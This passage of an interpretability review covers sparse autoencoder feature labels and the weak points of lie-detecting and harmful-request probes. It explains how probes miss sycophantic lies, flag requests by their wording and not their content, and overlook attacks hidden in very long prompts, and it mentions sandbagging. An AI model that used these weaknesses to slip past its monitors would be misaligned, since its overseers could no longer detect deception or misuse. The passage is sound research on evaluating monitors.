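Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features. If so, labels from smaller dictionaries would be provisional, and researchers could wait for a dictionary large enough to replace them. Leask and colleagues tested this by asking whether SAEs find "canonical" units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

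One test of completeness compared a dictionary of 768 features for GPT-2 with one of 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these fires on "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary did particularly badly on text where this feature fires, so it had missed some information. Searching the smaller dictionary's labels could not have turned up this feature at any level of detail.

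Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training an SAE on another SAE's feature directions. The new SAE learned 2,304 features from the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The capital-E part looks very similar to the absorbed S in "short". Given labels for a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not capture everything in the Einstein feature.

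Leask and colleagues also illustrate how a larger dictionary can lose a simple concept. Six features are enough to describe three colors and three shapes, with two active for each object. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active for each object. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for "blue". The objects that label covered are now split among three features, one for each shape.

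The evidence comes from two models and doesn't cover very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that best suits their task.

### Agreement between training runs

Labels may also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

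Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, paired the features from different runs as closely as possible, and got an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. This average is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which is a share of features. Song and colleagues also used a smaller model and dictionary, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. The papers do disagree about TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Song and colleagues found them among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than ordinary ReLU SAEs.

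The average similarity between paired features across runs was 0.96 for the most frequent features but only 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of the paired features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each of these label ratings is an average over only 20 pairs. About 83% of all pairs were in the top group, so for roughly one feature in six, the best match in another run would probably have a clearly different label.

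Two runs can disagree without either dictionary being wrong. In a simulation with known features, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries that were twice as large as necessary. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run. A dictionary that is larger than necessary can contain several good versions of one true feature, and different runs may learn different versions.

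Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group, they can reflect a structure that does recur. For example, two runs might learn the same plane in activation space but represent it with different pairs of directions. A label for one of those directions would then describe an arbitrary choice, even though the plane is real.

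### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that dictionaries are much more stable than the evidence on splitting suggests. It assumes that a model's activity is a sparse sum of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and proves from this that, with suitable sparsity and varied enough data, a small dictionary recovers the most common atoms and a larger one recovers those plus some rarer ones. Many features of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one, and broad features that disappear through splitting should eventually return.

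Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of feature directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched features by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

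They also found broad features that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the feature that best tracked an initial "a" fired on inputs starting with particular pairs of letters.

| Features in dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Someone might label the feature "starts with a" at all three sizes. The label fits well in the smallest and largest dictionaries, but in the middle one the feature misses most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". The middle dictionary has separate features for those pairs, and each also carries part of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues found that the dip at the middle size disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest ones had. Too much sparsity may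 therefore be a bigger cause of the gaps than dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries also separated some mixed features. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features fired for the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The dictionary of 131,072 had more specific features for these.

This is good evidence that common features survive a change of dictionary size, but it doesn't show that their labels do. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two features can still differ on many texts. Matches also make up only a small part of a large dictionary. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of 131,072.

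The theory also conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' view that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity won't eliminate absorption. In their experiment, allowing more active features per token reduced absorption but made the features less precise. Peng and colleagues would expect large dictionaries with the right sparsity to avoid the problem, but they have not tested this on the token-by-token activity of a language model, where researchers use most feature labels. They call such a test a natural next step.

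### How free is the choice of dictionary?

The comparison with maps is weakest in how much freedom the researcher has. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* points out that the same data can produce an almost infinite number of different maps. Nothing in the census prevents an official from joining two unlike neighborhoods. SAE training, by contrast, penalizes poor reconstruction and excess feature activity, so most ways of dividing up a model's activity would score badly.

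Peng and colleagues prove a strong version of this constraint. They assume that a set of atomic features reproduces a model's activity exactly, with at most $K$ of them active on any text, and that the texts contain enough different combinations of these features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activity with fewer than $K$ features active at a time, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ on some texts. They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree", for someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The person can describe that scene with one word, but to describe a tree in a field they need a second word to remove the sidewalk.

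Real dictionaries reproduce activity only approximately, so they can vary more than the theorem allows. Dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on different collections of text still shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Dictionaries are therefore much less arbitrary than census maps, at least for frequent features. The analogy fits better for rare features, which vary more between runs, and for the exact boundaries of broad features, which can change with sparsity. People investigating unusual behavior may well have to rely on rare features.

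### Relabeling the same firings

Because the modifiable areal unit problem has no general solution, Wong describes the practice of repeating an analysis with several sets of areas and reporting the range of results. The equivalent for features is to keep the tokens fixed and change the dictionary. Song and colleagues take a step in this direction by comparing labels across runs, but the runs all use one dictionary size, and the comparison covers features in general rather than the particular firings someone wants to explain.

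To test whether a conclusion depends on dictionary size, a researcher could first phrase it as a yes-or-no question, such as "is this text about law?". They could then run the same tokens through dictionaries of several sizes, label the active features by the same method each time, and check whether the labels support the conclusion. This doesn't always require new training, since Gemma Scope already has dictionaries of different sizes for the same layers.

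In the invented example below, a feature labeled "legal text" in a dictionary of 16,000 features fires on 200 tokens.

| What changes | Firings that still support "legal text" |
|---|---|
| Labels rewritten from a new sample of examples | 184 of 200 |
| New training run, 16,000 features | 178 of 200 |
| 65,000 features | 171 of 200 |
| 262,000 features | 140 of 200 |

The top row is a control. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw of examples can change a feature's score considerably, so some labels will change even if the dictionary doesn't. In the control, this noise accounts for 16 lost firings, and most of the difference at 65,000 features could be noise too. The loss of 60 firings at 262,000 is harder to attribute to noise. If the largest dictionary labels most of those 60 as Latin phrases, and the texts are about plant species, the original feature probably combined law with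 Latin. The conclusion would still hold for the firings on contracts, and the researcher would know which firings to exclude.

In this check, the researcher should also vary sparsity separately from dictionary size, because otherwise a gap caused by too few active features could look like an effect of size. They should ask the same question about tokens from unrelated text as well, because dozens of features may be active on a token, and one could have a label that seems to support the conclusion by chance.

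"Legal text" may become "contracts" in a larger dictionary without either label being wrong. Similarly, Wong notes that some geographers don't regard scale differences as a problem, because different processes operate at different scales. The test should therefore be whether a conclusion still holds when the dictionary size changes, even if the labels are worded differently.

Agreement across sizes also doesn't prove that a conclusion is right, because all of the dictionaries learn from the same model, often from the same corpus, and the same explainer may label them all. Dictionaries of every size could contain a feature like 14138, which fires on words common in arithmetic problems, and the explainer could label each of these features "reasoning".

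## Shared labels and scores averaged over a dictionary

People sometimes apply a feature's label to a firing it doesn't fit, and they can make the same error with a group of features by assuming that a statement about the group is true of each feature. Annotators sometimes give the same short label to dozens of features, and researchers often rate a whole dictionary by a single average score. The researchers who measured these effects do not compare them with the ecological fallacy.

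### How many features share a label

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzed a public collection of 722 hand-labeled features from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The features have only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covers 101 features, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. McCann calls this descriptive collision. It differs from polysemanticity because a label can be accurate for every feature that has it and still not identify any of them.

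McCann measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.50 bits. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The average over all $N$ features is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

which comes to 2.85 bits here, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. It is 6.7 bits for a "plural nouns" feature and zero for the 129 features that have a label to themselves.

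The size of the problem depends heavily on what one averages over. The average label covers 3.07 features (722 divided by 235), and more than half of the labels cover only one. But a feature picked at random is likely to come from a large group, because large groups contain more features. The average group size from the point of view of a feature is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

The squared sizes of the 15 largest groups sum to 14,588, so this average is at least 14,588 / 722, or about 20. The same discrepancy occurs with college class sizes, since most students may be in large classes even when most classes are small. Someone who looks up the label of a feature in a circuit diagram is in the student's position, so 20 is the more relevant figure.

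The problem is smaller for many users than these numbers suggest, because the collection mixes two models and many layers, and a user normally knows which model and layer a feature comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the models, an average of five or six per place. Knowing the place doesn't always help, since all ten features labeled "she" come from the same one. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so the collection is not a random sample of a dictionary's features.

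The feature counts also don't add up. McCann gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, less one duplicate, which makes 746 instead of 722. Even if the 24 missing features all had unique labels, 79% of the features would still share a label.

McCann expects more collision among automatic labels but has not measured it. The hand-written labels average only three words, while explainers usually produce longer phrases, so exact repeats may be rarer among automatic labels, even if many of them mean the same thing.

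Sharing a label does little harm if the features do the same thing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "bundles" of features for noun number and verb number that behaved almost identically. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer of a single SAE and suggest that they are fragments of one broader feature that the SAE split, so "coffee" may be a fair label for all five.

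But some features with the same label differ. The annotators in McCann's collection noted that some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra and others in scientific text or in several languages. Anyone who copies only the label loses these notes. Suppose most "plural nouns" features make a model more likely to continue with "are". Inferring from its label that a particular one does so would be the ecological fallacy, with features as the individuals.

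### Testing a label against similar features

A detection score doesn't measure whether features share a label, because each test involves only one feature. McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same score if they fire on exactly the same test texts. McCann acknowledges that the proof is trivial. Features that fire on all the same texts may also be real duplicates.

Two features that fire on different texts can also both score well under the same label. Suppose a feature fires only on espresso machines and has the label "coffee". The judge will recognize the texts where it fires, and will raise few false alarms because random text seldom mentions coffee. The test exposes overly broad labels better when the labeled pattern is common. Most passages contain a plural noun, so the label "plural nouns" will produce many false alarms for a feature that fires only on plural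 nouns in algebra.

McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature $f$ with its closest neighbors:

- Find the features whose firings overlap most with those of $f$. The overlap is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
- For each neighbor $g$, pair a text on which only $f$ fires with a text on which only $g$ fires.
- Give a judge the label of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to make the feature fire. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher rating to the text on which $f$ fires.

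If ties count as half, a label that doesn't separate $f$ from its neighbors scores about 0.5. Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor $g$ fires on plural nouns in biology. A judge given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer "the roots of both equations" to "the cells in both samples", but should get nearly every pair right if the label is "plural nouns in algebra". With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the judge would rate 64 texts, fewer than the 200 in the detection test that Paulo and colleagues used.

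Nobody has yet reported results from this test, and a low score would be ambiguous. If two features are near duplicates, hardly any texts will activate only one of them, and no label could distinguish them. A researcher would therefore need to report both the score and how much the features overlap.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports a related test in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote descriptions of 2,000 features in each of several SAEs, then had to match each description to one of five text snippets. It chose correctly 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The underlying model was trained on school math problems, so the snippets probably resembled each other more than random web text does. McCann's test would probably still be harder, because the wrong snippets here did not come from deliberately chosen neighbors.

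McCann also suggests an easier correction: dividing each label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would put every "plural nouns" feature below 0.01, however good its label. The correction would also penalize real duplicates, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

### Averages that count every feature equally

Researchers usually score a dictionary by scoring a sample of its features and taking the plain average. This is like averaging the illiteracy rates of the 48 states without regard to population, which would give Nevada as much influence as New York. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluations should take account of a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on a token:

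$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $x$, and a feature's mean dominance is the average of $\rho_i(x)$ over many tokens. The dictionaries had about 4,000 to 131,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. A plain average over 16,384 features would give those ten a combined weight of 0.06%.

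Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ranks features by mean dominance and samples 20 from each quarter of the ranking. An explainer labels each feature from its 20 strongest texts. A judge then sees the label and three other texts, one each of high, medium and low activation, and ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature. A feature's score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Three texts have six possible orders, so guessing would score about 17%.

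Zhang and Wang ran DAME on more than 600 SAEs. On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the other three quarters 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs, whereas it would score lower in about half if dominance made no difference. The table gives the results for seven types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep activity sparse.

| Type of SAE | Score of the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
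|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang attribute the lack of a deficit to training settings that left too many features active. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 active features per token, more than the number of dimensions in the model's activation, so no feature could be very dominant. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, where they could control sparsity and needed no judge. In this setting, dominant features matched a single concept significantly less clearly in 71 of 105 SAEs, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. The explanation therefore fits the JumpReLU results better than the Gated ones.

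The overall gap of 2.3 points is small, about one extra mistake in 43 questions, and both groups score far above chance. Even giving the dominant quarter all the weight would lower the average score only from about 63.5% to 61.8%.

But a quarter of a dictionary is a broad stratum. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary qualified for the test, the top quarter would contain 4,096, and a random sample of 20 from it would include at least one of the ten most dominant features only about 5% of the time. DAME could therefore miss a serious problem with the few features that matter most.

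The size of the gap also depends on which language models write and test the labels. Zhang and Wang repeated the test on six SAEs, replacing the original Mistral-7B with GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer, judge, or both. Dominant features did worse on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. van der Ben and colleagues also found that automatic scores depend more on pipeline choices, such as the explainer and the wording of the label, than on the SAE.

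Zhang and Wang tested whether dominant features need longer labels by raising the explainer's word limit from 15 to 30 and then 60 on 28 SAEs. Scores rose slightly for all features, but the gap stayed between 4.1 and 4.8 points.

It is less clear that the gap means the dominant features are more polysemantic, as Zhang and Wang interpret it. DAME measures how well a label predicts the strength of a feature's firing, and a label can predict where a feature fires without predicting how strongly. Zhang and Wang also ran a yes-or-no test on the same features in two SAEs with DAME deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and found no deficit. They conclude that the yes-or-no test misses the problem. The results are also consistent with labels that predict whether a feature fires equally well for dominant and other features, but predict strength less well for the dominant ones. In that case, dominant features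 might be as reliable as the others for someone who only needs to know whether a firing fits its label.

### Different labels for the same direction

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features are more often redundant. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such matches as the average active feature.

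Redundant features can have different labels if they fire in different places. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The two features add nearly the same vector to the model's activations because their decoder directions are similar, but they fire on different tokens because their encoder directions differ. Training may favor such a pair because only one of the two has to be active at a time.

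The example comes from an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on definite articles ("the"), while feature 46571 fires on possessives, such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In the text examined, one feature fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The similarity between their encoder directions is 0.21, compared with 0.74 between their decoder directions.

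To see whether the two features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each direction in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. They measured the logit of "aim", the model's raw score for that word as the next token. On average, one direction raised the logit by 0.56 and the other by 0.61, and their effects had a similarity of 0.94. The pair also raised the logit by an average of 0.47 more than control pairs whose decoder directions were less alike. This is good evidence for one pair, but it covers only one target word.

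The labels "definite articles" and "possessives" could both accurately describe what makes these features fire without showing that the features share a function. Someone studying how the model prepares for a noun might find one feature by its label and miss the other. A circuit diagram would split their common effect between two units with different names, and each might look less important than it is. Sharding is distinct from absorption, but the two can occur together. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as in sharding, and that in 15.3% one feature fired mostly where the other also fired.

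### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A high average score might reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models' initial weights, from before training. An explainer labeled 100 features from each SAE, and a judge tested the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

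In many settings, particularly with larger models, the labels from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation, and the scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore depend on whether words have consistent representations, but they don't show whether the network has been trained.

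A likely reason is that even a random network treats a word similarly each time it appears. An SAE can then learn a feature for one word, and a label naming that word will score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models it was usually smaller and did not grow this way. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same average score even if one consists mostly of single-word features and the other includes many abstract ones.

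A label such as "the word 'lock'" is still true of a feature in a random network if the feature fires on that word. But a high average score for the dictionary does not show that a particular feature represents something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They tested one family of models with one explainer, and the smallest random models got relatively low scores. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline.

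Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The labels for this version's features scored 0.88 in a yes-or-no test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Under the usual matching threshold of 0.7, every feature would still count as the same as its random starting direction. However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder could learn without restriction.

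Labels scored much lower when the encoder directions were fixed at random values, with only about 30% of features above 0.7. This is expected because the encoder determines where a feature fires, and the test measures only that. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

They also show that weighting by activity can hide problems. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activity, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent. Explained variance depends mostly on features that contribute a lot of activity, so it can be high even when nearly all the rare features are missing. A plain average over learned features would not reveal the missing ones either, because it includes only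 features in the dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly address the problem of random networks. They also found high detection scores for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not recur when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. On the trained GPT-2, about 45% of the features in one layer recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 8% recurred in at most 5%. Measuring a feature's recurrence therefore adds information beyond its detection score.

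The wording of a label also gives some indication of whether its feature will recur. Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for the least stable features but only 11% for the most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 100 labels, each marked as belonging to one of these two groups, without explaining what the groups were. GPT-5 then sorted 100 new labels with 88% accuracy.

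## Probes and steering directions judged by average results

Probes and steering directions raise the same problem as feature labels, even though the researcher chooses the concept in advance. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy over a set of test texts and a steering direction by its average effect over a set of prompts, but people then apply both to one text at a time.

### A lie detector with 93.7% accuracy

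Suppose a company tests a lie-detecting probe on 1,000 answers from a model. Of these, 900 come from role-play, where the probe is right 98% of the time, and 100 come from business email, where it is right 55% of the time. The overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 93.7\%$$

Someone who relies on the probe's published accuracy of 93.7% to judge a single email commits the ecological fallacy in the strict sense. Emails make up a tenth of the test but account for 45 of the 63 errors. If half of the emails contain lies, the probe's 55% accuracy on them is barely better than guessing. A probe that was right 93.7% of the time on both kinds of text would have the same published accuracy and be far more useful for email.

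Machine learning fairness researchers have named several causes of such a gap. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use "aggregation bias" for fitting a single model to groups whose inputs relate differently to the outcome. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so a single model that predicts complications of diabetes may suit no group well, even if the training data represent every group equally. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for having too few examples of a group, and "evaluation bias" for tests that fail to reveal poor results, for instance because an overall score can mask failure in one group.

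The remedy depends on why the probe does poorly on email. If it had too few emails in its training data, adding more should help. If the model's activity differs between lying in an email and lying in role-play, a single linear probe may be unable to detect both well, and the company would need separate probes or a more flexible one. Publishing the accuracy for each kind of text warns users not to rely on the probe for email, although it doesn't improve the probe.

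### Failures on particular kinds of text

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used nine sets of prompts and combined the results into one weighted error. False alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The table shows five of the probes.

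| Probe | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within short windows | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| 20 attention heads, highest scores only | 4.50% | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |

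The linear probe averages its score over every token in the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 200 tokens has a weight of about 0.02%, so it barely changes the average. The ordinary attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others but fails in nearly the same way. A probe that scores each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score avoids most of the problem, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

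The attention probe that misses 88% of the long attacks has a lower weighted error than the 20-head probe that misses none. This ranking is defensible, since the 20-head probe raises many more false alarms. But the attention probe's weighted error of 3.53% doesn't show that it is nearly useless for telling whether a particular long prompt contains an attack. Kramár and colleagues published the breakdown, which makes the failure easy to find.

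Lie detectors also fail on particular kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of text they were trained on, and those for the five types of statement also worked well on each other's data.

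They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The score was about the same when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. It is debatable whether such a statement is a lie, but the low score on sycophantic lies is a clear failure.

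When Ying and colleagues trained a single linear probe on all of these kinds of text together, it did well on all of them. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the problem looks more like representation bias than aggregation bias, because a direction that suited every group existed but training on only some of the groups did not find it. This is encouraging for known kinds of lie, but developers can't add training examples of a kind nobody has thought of.

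Tests on new data often change several things at once, such as the topic, the style and how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied these separately for probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions from one exam collection as a patient, a clinician taking notes or a casual internet user might phrase them. They then trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

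On average, AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the writing style changed and by about 0.03 when the medical specialty changed. It fell by 0.12 on a second exam collection and by 0.21 on a third. Mishra and colleagues rewrote questions from the third collection in the style of the first and found that style did not explain the drop, so they suspect that the probes partly depend on how a dataset was put together. Their method probably understates the style effect somewhat relative to the dataset effect, because for each style they reported the layer that worked best on that style's test questions, but for new datasets they kept the layer that had worked best on the original textbook questions.

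A probe's output can even reverse. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On statements containing "not", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, possibly because the earlier layers represent whether terms such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, which reliably indicates truth only in statements without "not". A test with equal numbers of both kinds of statement could give a score near 0.5, the same as for a probe that detects nothing, because the two strong, opposite relations would cancel out.

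More access to the model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied how many of the model's layers the detector could read, how many examples it had and how large it was. Access to a single hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, reading more layers did not always help, but using a larger detector still did. The data came from Liars' Bench, a collection whose creators had found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially those that the transcript alone does not reveal.

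### Probes that detect something else

A probe can also succeed on its test by tracking a confound, something that tends to accompany the named concept. Breaking down accuracy by subgroup reveals this only if at least one subgroup contains examples where one is present without the other.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes for harmful requests in seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but detected only 0% to 43% of the requests in two unseen collections made up entirely of harmful requests. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in one new dataset and only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another, so its flagging rate was about ten times higher for harmless requests.

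To find out what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

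A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. This shows that wording was enough to separate the classes, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on wording. The replacement test is stronger evidence because it changes the content while keeping the form.

Testing a probe on other topics does not rule out a confounder that is present in every topic. *Rift* (2026) reports training a probe of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts. The probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and probes trained on the other topics transferred just as well. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers instead of deception. If the lies in every topic had the same recognizable form, perfect transfer would not be evidence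 against that possibility.

Despite their weaknesses, labels can help find directions that transfer better. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activity of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, the directions along which it varies most. A language model read the texts at both extremes of each component and rated whether it seemed to represent deception in a way that would carry over to new settings. Probes restricted to the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice of components on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Ordinary probes gave the most weight to directions that seemed to represent surface features of the training data.

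### Separating mistakes from uncertainty

SAE features can be confounded in the same way as probes. Models make more mistakes when they are uncertain, so a feature that is more active on wrong answers may be tracking uncertainty. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated uncertainty from correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

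The models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Patel and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty on each question by the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ it gave to the options:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and about 1.39 when the options are equally likely. The researchers classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest. Dividing each class into right and wrong answers gives a two-by-two table.

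Patel and colleagues compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find features related to uncertainty alone, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to find features related to mistakes alone. This is stratification, since each comparison holds one property roughly fixed while the other varies. In Llama, 700 features were significantly more active only in the uncertainty comparison ("pure uncertainty" features), 255 only in the mistake comparison ("pure incorrectness" features) and 102 in both ("confounded" features).

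They then suppressed features by setting their activation to zero. Of 137 pure incorrectness features tested one at a time in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. In Gemma, 42% of 195 had no effect. The average change was −0.03 percentage points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma. Someone who labeled one of these features "the model is making a mistake" and suppressed it to prevent mistakes would usually find that it didn't help. Suppressing pure uncertainty features reduced accuracy much more, by as much as 10.2 points in Llama.

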